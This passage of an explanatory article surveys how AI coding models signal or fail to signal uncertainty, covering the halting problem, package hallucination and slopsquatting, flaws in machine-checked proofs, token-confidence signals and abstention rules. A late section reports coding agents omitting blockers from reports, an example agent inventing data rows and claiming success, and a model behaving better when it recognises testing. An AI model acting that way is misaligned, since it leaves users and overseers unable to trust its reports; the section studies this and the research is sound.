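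*Rice's theorem*, from 1951, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as returning 0 or −1 on every input. For any program Q and input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs Q on x and then returns 0. The new program has the property exactly when Q halts on x, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.

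Both results rule out a single method that works for every program, but proofs about particular programs, such as the one above, are still possible. Some programs are very hard to analyze. One example is a loop that halves x if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and stops at 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this loop halts for every positive starting number. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done by AI agents, lists the full conjecture as open. The site also has a computer-checked proof that at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln n steps.

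Restricting the language also makes it easier to determine whether a program halts. If a program must fix the number of passes before each loop starts, and cannot call itself, it always halts, but programmers can no longer write some useful programs. Limiting the size of numbers makes halting decidable too, since a program with finitely many possible states must eventually stop or repeat one. But two 64-bit variables alone have 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, so this limit is of little practical use.

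The remaining option is to abstain, as existing verification tools do when they answer "unknown" instead of "halts" or "does not halt". Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a competition for such tools. The competition gives 2 points for a correct "halts", 1 for a correct "does not halt" with valid evidence, and 0 for "unknown". A wrong "halts" loses 32 points and a wrong "does not halt" loses 16. By the arithmetic used earlier for test scores, either answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 16/17 chance of being right, or about 94%.

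The models seldom abstained on their own. GPT-5 answered "unknown" 0.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.3%. Sampling ten verdicts for each program and counting any disagreement as "unknown" raised the score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 225 to 2,895, and GPT-4o's from −5,145 to 546. With the same rule, GPT-5 and Claude scored high enough to rank second and third among the specialised tools in the 2025 competition.

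The models were much better at judging whether a program halts than at giving evidence for their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program did not halt, its description of an endless path through the program passed an automatic check only 41% of the time. A developer could use the models' answers as a good confidence signal, but most came without a proof.

### Learning a language from its assertions

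A developer can run an interpreter, but a model trained only on text has no access to one. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that source code alone contains no information about how to execute it. Others replied that code often includes tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers usually write assertions that pass, so the text contains evidence about which expressions have equal values.

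Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such evidence could ever be enough. They gave an imaginary learner an *assertion oracle*, which answers questions about two expressions e and e′ in a context κ, meaning the text around them:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner asks the oracle finitely many questions about an expression, then writes a representation of it. A second program, without access to the oracle, compares the representations of two expressions. To succeed, for every context where both expressions are valid, it must correctly decide whether they have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this *emulation*.

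Their first theorem shows that emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in arithmetic without variables. To represent 2+2, the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals 2+2, stopping at "4". Starting from 1+3, it also stops at "4", so the two expressions get the same representation.

Assignment breaks this condition. In the tiny program, x starts at 3 and becomes 1 after one pass, so the learner cannot represent it by a single value. The second theorem shows that emulation can then be impossible. It uses a family of Python-based languages that differ only in a secret constant M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Each program sets a number n and defines a function, `leq()`, that returns whether n is less than M. The learner has to work out when `leq()` equals `True`.

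If M is infinite, they are equal for every n. The learner must stop querying at some point, so suppose the largest n it tried was 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, and produced the same representations. Yet at n = 1,001, `leq()` is true in one language and false in the other, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them.

Bouyamourn's theorem about factual text also relies on two worlds that give the model the same evidence. The result here is also narrower than it may sound. It does not show that variables make a language unlearnable, because anyone who knows M can work out every program in the family, and the tiny language has no secret constant. The theorem requires the learner to make no errors across infinitely many contexts. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 questions would locate M closely enough, because each one can halve the range.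 The theorem also requires an answer every time. A learner that could abstain would be right about every n up to 1,000 and could say "I don't know" beyond that.

Real models are at a disadvantage to this learner because they can't choose their questions and some of the assertions they read are wrong. But they have the advantage of reading manuals, explanations and printed outputs, and some developers train them on records of program runs. Merrill and colleagues expect a similar limit for natural language but write that they have not proved anything about it. In the same year, Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that nobody had a definitive reason to think models could not come to understand language.

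### Predicting a run without running it

Researchers can measure how much a model has learned about what code does by asking it to predict a program's output. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter version of CWM. Without records of Python runs in its training, the model correctly predicted 44.6% of outputs for short functions, so it had learned a good deal from other text. Adding those records raised its accuracy to 73.9% but did not improve its score on repairing real software.

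The benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each program gets one input that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. In one example, the loop makes 5 passes on the short input and 1,002 on the long one. Two further tasks ask for the values of several variables inside the loop and just after it. The models could not run code.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning |
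|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a short run | 93.0% | 91.5% | 46.2% |
| Output of a longer run | 77.0% | 71.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5% | 52.8% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 39.8% | 12.6% |

Longer inputs also change which branches a program takes and how large its numbers get, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. On one routine from a graph library, the best setting got 6 of 120 questions right and the others got none. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol, and they may do better. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 became substantially less accurate when researchers made small changes to the inputs, or rewrote the programs without changing what they do.

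When a model judges a program correct by reading it, that judgment is a confidence signal, and it is probably less reliable for programs with long runs. Running the program gives a better label when doing so is safe and takes little compute.

### What tests and requests leave open

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests with inputs 3, 4 and 10 would all support the false claim that the loop always returns 0 or −1. Testing every input is rarely possible. A single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Good testers try zero, negative numbers and other inputs likely to cause failures, but they can miss failures they did not think of. Developers also need *oracle tests*, trusted tests written independently of the model, because a model that misunderstands a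 task can write tests with the same mistake.

Someone also has to know the expected result. Suppose a user asks for a program that keeps taking 2 away from a number until nothing is left. For an input of −5, the user may want −5, 0 or an error message, and for 3, the user may or may not accept −1. Running the program on −5 shows only that it returns −5. If the request has several readings, a program can be right under one and wrong under another, so the model would do better to ask which one the user meant than to abstain.

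Claims in English have the same problem. "It always returns 0 or −1" could refer to every whole number x, which would make it false, or only to x above 0, which would make it true. Someone has to choose which meaning to test before a program can check the claim. If a language model chooses, it can turn a false claim into a true one without anyone noticing.

Some false claims about a program concern something other than its output, such as how much memory it uses. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 impossible requests. One asked for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. A program that stores every item would pass an ordinary test of the count, but the claim that it uses fixed memory would be false. In 43% of the hallucinated responses, the code could compile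 and run, and the only falsehood was in a comment, a name or the explanation.

The models hallucinated on 54% of these requests and refused 31%. Two thirds of the hallucinations carried no warning. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not estimate how often models hallucinate in everyday use. On similar requests that were possible, only 1 of 1,547 responses was a mistaken refusal, so the models had a great deal of room to abstain more.

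### Packages that do not exist

Programmers rely on *packages*, bundles of code that others have published in public registries. Few facts are easier to check than whether a package exists, yet models still invent package names. An attacker can register a package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it, which is called *slopsquatting*.

In a study of 2024 models, about 5% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same roughly 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026.

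| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Replies with an invented package | Replies without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per reply. It declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, which lowers its per-reply rate because a reply without code can't name a package. About 3.1% of its replies with code contained an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the group.

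Smaller models do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports average rates between 18% and 48% for open models from three families. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 63% of its Rust packages. That study asked models to recommend packages, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Churilov's.

Model size helps less with nonexistent packages and features than with other impossible requests. Dasu and colleagues found that the hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities and contradictory requirements fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For plausible packages and features that do not exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Theory can show that an algorithm is impossible, but a model cannot deduce whether anyone has published a package called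 `dotenv-vault-lite`. No such package existed, and 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a case in which Llama 3.1 8B listed both real and invented packages for the same task. The model had learned some of the right packages, but its boundary between known and unknown packages was unreliable.

Software can look up each package name before showing it to the user, and *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names while the model is still generating them. With a complete list of packages, either check can establish whether a package exists without relying on the model's judgement, but not whether it is safe or suits the task. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Lookups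 can also go wrong because the name a programmer imports can differ from the name of the package. An earlier version of the study therefore counted 26 correct import statements as inventions shared by all five models.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A proof can cover every input, and a computer can check the proof. *Lean* is a programming language in which people also write theorems and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small program, checks that each proof follows from the definitions and accepted rules.

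Lean's website (2026) features a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that AI wrote in Lean and proved correct. One theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit returns the original. No set of tests could establish this for so many inputs. The theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged, but the project rules that out with further proofs about the compression method. The code also passed zlib's tests.

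kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. A Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the code that the AI had written in Lean. It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A file of 156 bytes could crash it by declaring an enormous size. The other was in the C++ software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assume to be correct.

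The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help, that Lean accepted. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that the proof exploited an error in the kernel and that they released a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean's release notes add that an independent checker did not have this error, but that Kumar had also found a way to exploit a different error in that checker. Using several checkers makes such failures less likely but does not rule them out.

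Even a sound kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the intended claim. Suppose someone translates the tiny loop into Lean using natural numbers. These have no negative values, so subtraction stops at 0 and 1 − 2 is 0. Lean would accept a proof that the translated program always returns 0, although the original returns −1 when given 3.

Karazoupis (2026) used the same feature deliberately in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In his altered version, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The proof of this version passed all six kernel checks. It is correct, but it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

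A mistake in the other direction, one that makes the formal statement false, is less dangerous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, so nobody can prove it and the error comes to light. The post also discusses 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. Reading a formal statement can also take a lot of work. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

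This problem came up in OpenAI's 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed the proof as a committee of outside experts and described their review in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, so they concentrated on comparing its definitions and statements with the standard ones. OpenAI's first theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

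*ProofVMM* (2026) proves that no program can decide in every case whether a translation preserves meaning, even when the text has no ambiguous sentences. It also examines a machine-written formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, and finds that the formal version changed the original paper's assumptions about derivatives.

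## Confidence signals on generated programs

Good tests are the best check on whether a program works, but someone has to write them, and a user asking for a new function seldom has any. Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them when it generates the program. If low probabilities reliably marked faulty programs, a coding assistant could withhold those programs or limit testing to them.

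*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested this idea on four small open models. The signals were weak, and in some settings the programs with the highest confidence were the worst.

### One wrong loop among predictable tokens

Suppose the task is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are less than a given distance apart. This function compares every number with every later one:

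```
def has_close_pair(numbers, gap):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < gap:
                return True
    return False
```

This one compares only neighbours:

```
def has_close_pair(numbers, gap):
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[i + 1]) < gap:
            return True
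    return False
```

For the list 1, 5, 1.2 and a gap of 0.5, the correct answer is `True`, because 1 and 1.2 are only 0.2 apart. The all-pairs function finds this pair, but the adjacent-pairs function misses it and returns `False`. No single token in the adjacent-pairs function is a mistake in itself. The function would be correct, and faster, if the list were always sorted.

Rathnasuriya and Yang give an example from CodeLlama, one of their four models. It produced an all-pairs solution that passed the tests and an adjacent-pairs solution that failed. The average token probability was about the same for both.

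One reason is dilution, as with the sentence about Peano's birth year. Much of a program consists of brackets, colons, indentation and repeated variable names, which are easy to predict, so one doubtful token barely changes the average.

The wrong step may not have a low probability. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so once the model has opened a single loop, the tokens that compare `numbers[i]` with `numbers[i + 1]` can all be highly probable. The error was to leave out the inner loop, and a model that has misread the task may assign high probability to that too. By contrast, a choice between the names `i` and `index` can split the probability evenly without affecting what the program does.

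A model that writes a program assigns probabilities to individual tokens, but tests check the behavior of the whole program. This mismatch is smaller for models that classify code, for example as vulnerable or safe. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines such a model's confidence as the probability of its predicted label, so the probability applies directly to the answer being checked.

### Twenty-three signals and four models

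Rathnasuriya and Yang used instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B ("QwenCoder" below) and OpenCoder 8B. The models wrote Python for three benchmarks. HumanEval+ has 164 short functions, MBPP+ has 378 introductory problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 longer tasks that together use 139 libraries. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

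They computed 17 signals during or after generation. Some summarise the token probabilities of one program. Others compare up to ten sampled programs, by their probabilities or by how similar their text is. The rest are another language model's judgments of the program, made without running it. They also computed six signals before generation, from the prompt alone. The next section covers methods that run the sampled programs.

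The table gives the AUC for telling passing programs from failing ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of this comparison because several models passed too few of its tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Best of the 17 signals | Perplexity | Another model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.530 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.632 | 0.623 | 0.514 |
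| HumanEval+ | OpenCoder | 0.640 | 0.630 | 0.601 |
| HumanEval+ | QwenCoder | 0.681 | 0.617 | 0.507 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.696 | 0.561 | 0.538 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 0.660 | 0.517 | 0.631 |
| MBPP+ | QwenCoder | 0.629 | 0.622 | 0.522 |

The best signal stayed below 0.70, roughly the low end of the range for factual questions in the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed.

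The "best" column also overstates the performance a developer can expect, because it shows whichever signal scored highest in each case, and a developer has to choose a signal before seeing the results. The signal that reached 0.681 for QwenCoder on HumanEval+ scored between 0.50 and 0.51 for CodeLlama and OpenCoder on the same tasks, which is about chance level. A signal that combines the probabilities of several sampled programs did best for three of the four models on MBPP+, but it reached only 0.565 for QwenCoder.

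The signals taken before generation were no more reliable. One reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, but most results were between 0.52 and 0.62. These signals can indicate that a request is hard or vague, but they can't detect mistakes the model makes later, while generating the program.

Rathnasuriya and Yang conclude that developers should not carry a confidence threshold over from one model or kind of task to another.

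### High confidence in failing programs

The averages show why the ranking is so poor. For each program, Rathnasuriya and Yang averaged the probabilities of all its tokens and, separately, those of the least probable tenth, in case uncertainty was concentrated in a few places.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | All tokens, passing | All tokens, failing | Lowest tenth, passing | Lowest tenth, failing |
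|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 46.0% | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.542 | 0.525 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.609 | 0.589 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 71.2% | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| MBPP+ | QwenCoder | 65.9% | 0.901 | 0.881 | 0.480 | 0.439 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.5% | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.602 | 0.730 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.511 | 0.498 |
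| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| BigCodeBench | QwenCoder | 8.2% | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.455 | 0.574 |

On MBPP+, confidence was 0.2 to 2 percentage points higher for programs that passed than for those that failed. Confidence varied by more than that among passing programs alone, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Using only the lowest tenth of confidence values widened the gap in most cases, but also increased the spread. Entropy, which accounts for all the tokens the model might have chosen and not only the one it did, gave similar results.

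On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and QwenCoder had higher confidence in their failing programs than in their passing ones, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Rathnasuriya and Yang do not identify a cause. QwenCoder's pass rate of 8% is oddly low for a model that matched DeepSeek-Coder on the other two benchmarks, so many of its failures may share a cause, such as formatting answers in a way the tests reject. A model could repeat such a formatting error with near certainty. If so, the reversal would partly reflect this setup, but a developer could easily run into something similar.

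### Keeping only the most confident programs

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested how useful these signals are in practice by ranking each model's programs by average confidence and keeping only the top part of the list. If the signal works, selective accuracy should rise as coverage falls.

On MBPP+, the pass rate rose with confidence for some models. CodeLlama passed 46% of all tasks and 66% of the tenth it was most confident about. QwenCoder passed 66% overall and 80% in its most confident quarter. DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate rose only slightly. OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four, showed no gain, passing 71% overall, 71% in its top tenth and 67% in its top quarter. A tenth of MBPP+ is only 38 programs, so differences of a few points mean little.

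The BigCodeBench results were much worse. None of CodeLlama's 114 most confident programs, the top tenth, passed, although about 7 of a random 114 would have. Even its top quarter, 285 programs, contained none that passed. QwenCoder's top tenth also contained no passing programs, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Keeping only the most confident programs modestly raised the pass rate for DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder.

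A model's accuracy therefore did not predict how well its confidence ranked its programs. OpenCoder wrote more correct programs than any other model, but its confidence barely helped identify them.

### More certain after instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning*, which trains a base model on requests and good responses, made the models more confident in programs that failed. On MBPP+, OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and their average entropy halved. Its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the AUC changed little, from 0.523 to 0.509.

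After instruction tuning, DeepSeek-Coder was also more confident in its failing programs, but its confidence became better at separating passing programs from failing ones. The base model had an AUC of 0.439, so it tended to be more confident in failing programs than in passing ones. The tuned model's AUC was 0.565. Confidence can therefore rise whether or not it gets better at ranking programs, and a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next.

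In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, rescaling could correct much of the overconfidence caused by preference training, because the model's confidence still carried information about which answers were right. OpenCoder's confidence carried very little of this information for rescaling to recover.

### What recalibration can and can't repair

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried rescaling, which improved one measure, the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of passing and the result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. On BigCodeBench, rescaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average confidence from 0.856 to 0.061.

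A simple case explains most of that improvement. Suppose a signal gives every program the same confidence c, and a share p of the programs pass. Then

Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

CodeLlama's average confidence on BigCodeBench was about 0.955 for almost every program, but 6.5% of the programs passed. The formula gives 0.79 + 0.06 = 0.85, very close to the measured 0.856. The first term, which comes from the gap between confidence and pass rate, accounts for nearly all of the error. Recalibration removes this term by lowering the confidence c to the pass rate p. The remaining term is 0.061, which equals the score after recalibration.

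Anyone could get that score without a confidence signal, by predicting a 6.5% chance for every program. The *Brier skill score* allows for this:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p))

The skill score is 0 for a signal that does no better than always predicting the pass rate, and 1 for perfect predictions. CodeLlama's average confidence scored about 0.001 on both BigCodeBench and MBPP+. The highest score for any model or signal was 0.041.

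The method uses four fifths of the programs to fit a curve that converts confidence into a chance of passing, then applies the curve to the rest. If passing and failing programs have almost the same confidence, the best curve is nearly flat at the pass rate. The result is well calibrated, but like the signal in the first section that gave 60% to every answer, it gives no reason to accept one program and reject another. It may still help to tell a user that a model solves about 46% of problems like this one.

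A confidence signal can be useful even when its skill score is near zero. QwenCoder's average confidence on MBPP+ had a skill of at most 0.03 after recalibration, yet the quarter of its programs with the highest confidence had a pass rate 14 percentage points higher than its programs overall. Because the score is based on squared errors over all the programs, it can stay near zero despite a useful difference at one end of the ranking.

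Generating more programs did not remove the need for a better confidence signal. Rathnasuriya and Yang had each model try every MBPP+ task 50 times. CodeLlama still failed about 90 of the 378 tasks every time, DeepSeek-Coder about 57, and the other two models between 45 and 50. The models solved most tasks either reliably or hardly ever. When some of the 50 programs were correct, they were identified using the benchmark's tests, which a user without tests couldn't do.

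### Telling a code model that it may decline

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to give it that option in the prompt. Rathnasuriya and Yang told models to write a program only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Their prompt described a high penalty for mistakes and none for declining. If a correct answer is worth one point and declining is worth zero, a 95% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer, so a model that followed the rule should decline often.

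One MBPP+ problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder did not decline, and wrote a function that checks for the *sum* of two squares. That function wrongly rejects 3, which is 4 − 1, and wrongly accepts 2, which is 1 + 1. Because the function would be a good answer to a different question, the model could have assigned high probability to every token in it.

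Rathnasuriya and Yang write that all four models showed the same tendency, but they give only this one example. They don't report how often each model declined, or how many of its answers were wrong with and without the prompt. The example shows that the instruction can fail, but not whether it helps a little.

The larger models in earlier sections provide better evidence. GPT-5 hardly ever answered "unknown" on the halting problem. On factual questions, stated penalties made models abstain more often, but still not often enough. A prompt probably changes how willing a model is to answer more than it improves how well the model chooses which questions to decline.

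Rathnasuriya and Yang suggest using confidence to choose the next step, instead of directly accepting or declining the program. The system should ask the user if the request is ambiguous, look up any outside information the program depends on, such as how a library behaves, and test or analyse the code if the risk is in the code itself. In the adjacent-pairs case, asking whether the list is sorted would settle whether the faster function is acceptable. However, a low average probability does not show which of these problems a program has.

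### Correctness in the hidden states

A model might contain information about its mistakes that its token probabilities do not reflect. Rathnasuriya and Yang looked for such information in CodeLlama and QwenCoder on HumanEval+. They measured the *effective rank* of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions that the states for a program's tokens spread over. In many middle and later layers, failing programs had a higher effective rank than passing ones.

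They call this analysis exploratory, and it is not a working detector. They report neither an AUC nor an adjustment for program length. Longer programs have more tokens, which can spread over more directions, and harder tasks tend to need longer programs, so length could explain the difference.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran a more direct test by training a probe on Qwen3-4B with 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the first program would be correct. Its AUC on held-out problems was 0.881, far higher than that of any signal in Rathnasuriya and Yang's comparison.

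Harder problems tend to have longer statements, so Di Cicco checked how much of the probe's performance came from length. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. After removing the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still reached 0.842. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, and a probe could learn to recognise hard topics unrelated to length. Because the probe runs before the program is written, it can estimate how likely this model is to fail on a task of this kind, but it can't detect a specific error such as a missing inner loop. That estimate is enough for deciding whether to try. Attempts to fix failed programs succeeded too rarely for Di Cicco to study them, so declining at the start would have lost little for this model.

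Comparing two programs written for the same task removes differences in difficulty. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes earlier work that contrasted a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task. The resulting direction ranked the correct program above the incorrect one without running either, but the model's output probabilities and stated confidence did not. In the paper's example, which is much like the two functions above, the correct program loops over the even positions in a list and the incorrect one loops over the odd positions.

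Hidden states may contain more information about correctness than token probabilities do, which would explain these results. The results don't show that the model uses this information, and probes, unlike token probabilities, need labelled programs for training. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison is uneven. On factual questions, probes looked less impressive once researchers compared them with predictions from the question alone, and the pre-generation result needs the same comparison.

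Programmers would benefit most from a signal that points to the doubtful part of a program. HALT, the fine-tuning method that cuts an answer at its first error, struggled here because its checker often picked the wrong line. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gets its labels from repairs instead. It compares programs that models wrote for more than 1,000 difficult problems with repaired versions that passed hidden tests, and marks the parts that changed as those that should have had low confidence. If a counter ends one too high, the line marked is the one the repair changed, which is somewhat arbitrary because another repair could have changed a different line.

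A probe that reads a single token's hidden state may miss an error in how two lines fit together. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) therefore also tries probes that join the states of several tokens, and others that read the states of all the code tokens in order. This last kind can be applied line by line to look for the error.

### Larger models

Rathnasuriya and Yang studied four models, all small by the standards of late 2026, so their findings may not hold for larger commercial models. This is hard for outsiders to test because the methods used in the study need token probabilities and hidden states, which companies often do not release.

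The evidence from larger models is indirect, but it suggests that better signals are possible. Two examples discussed earlier are P(IK), after Anthropic trained it on the results of other Python functions, and disagreement among GPT-5's repeated answers on the halting problem. Neither shows that a large model's raw token probabilities can identify its bad programs.

Those probabilities could become less useful because many current models write out their reasoning before the program. By the time such a model writes the code, its reasoning may already include a plan to compare neighbours, which would make the tokens that carry out this plan highly predictable. Any doubt would have appeared earlier, in the choice of plan.

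*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trains probes on three larger code models, CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B. The probes predict from the end of the prompt whether the code will work, and separately whether it will both work and be secure. The second prediction is useful because a program can pass every functional test and still have a security flaw. As the title indicates, small changes to a prompt can introduce such flaws, so a label marking a task as one the model can handle may hold only for one wording of the request.

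### Agents that leave out what went wrong

Coding agents edit files, run commands and read the results over many steps, then report to the user. The report works as a statement of confidence, because a user who reads "Done, all tests pass" will probably not check much further.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, which it calls "Blocker Deception". Both models scored about the same as their predecessor on most of the other alignment tests, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which relays the system card's results.

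Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that reads sales figures and to check it against last year's data. The data file is missing, so the agent makes up a few rows, runs the program on them and reports that it works. A better report would add that the file was missing and that the program has not run on real data. This is a form of partial abstention, and the agent can do it without estimating hidden errors because it already knows from an error message that the file is missing.

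That makes the problem easier to reduce than the one with the adjacent-pairs function, where the model may have had no sign of trouble. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and found that they substantially reduced the omissions. If an instruction is enough to bring the missing information into the report, the model had access to it and was leaving it out. Developers can also check reports without relying on the model by having software list the failed commands and compare the list with what the agent wrote.

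OpenAI's tests may underestimate how much GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out in ordinary use. According to the system card, it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and it may behave better when it does.

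## Abstention rules that run sampled programs

A developer can estimate a model's uncertainty about a coding task by comparing what its programs do, rather than using its token probabilities. The system samples many programs for the same task, runs them all on the same inputs, and groups those that give the same outputs. If no group is large enough, the system abstains.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the close-pairs task from the previous section. Six compare all pairs and four compare only neighbours. With the list 1, 2, 3 and a gap of 0.5, all ten return `False`. With the list 1, 5, 1.2 and the same gap, six return `True` and four return `False`. The system can detect this disagreement without being given the correct answer, `True`. The largest group contains 60% of the programs, and a threshold determines whether that is enough for the system to answer rather than abstain.

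### The chance that every attempt fails

A rule of this kind, CodeRefuser, comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*. It judges the task and not a single program: the model should decline if it would probably fail even with several attempts. Their measure, H@k, is the chance that k randomly chosen programs are all wrong:

H@k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

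Here n is the number of programs the model wrote, c is the number that pass the oracle tests, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

There are 120 ways to choose three programs from ten. If two of the ten are correct, 56 of those choices contain only wrong programs, so H@3 is 56/120, or 0.47. If three are correct, H@3 is 35/120, or 0.29, and if four are correct, it is 20/120, or 0.17. With a tolerance of 0.2, the model should abstain when two or three programs are correct and attempt the task when four are.

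With many samples, H@3 is close to the cube of the failure rate, so a tolerance of 0.2 allows any task on which at least 42% of the programs are right. A user who receives only one program could get a wrong one more than half the time. The standard suits a user who can try three programs and recognise the one that works.

### From sampled programs to a decision

H@k requires oracle tests, which a new task doesn't have. CodeRefuser therefore estimates from the programs' behaviour whether H@k is too high:

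1. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests for the task.
2. Software runs every program on every test.
3. A filter removes tests that seem invalid.
4. Programs with identical outputs on all the remaining tests form a group.
5. The system calculates a score, either the largest group's share of the programs or the semantic entropy of the groups.
6. It abstains if the largest share is too small or the entropy too high.

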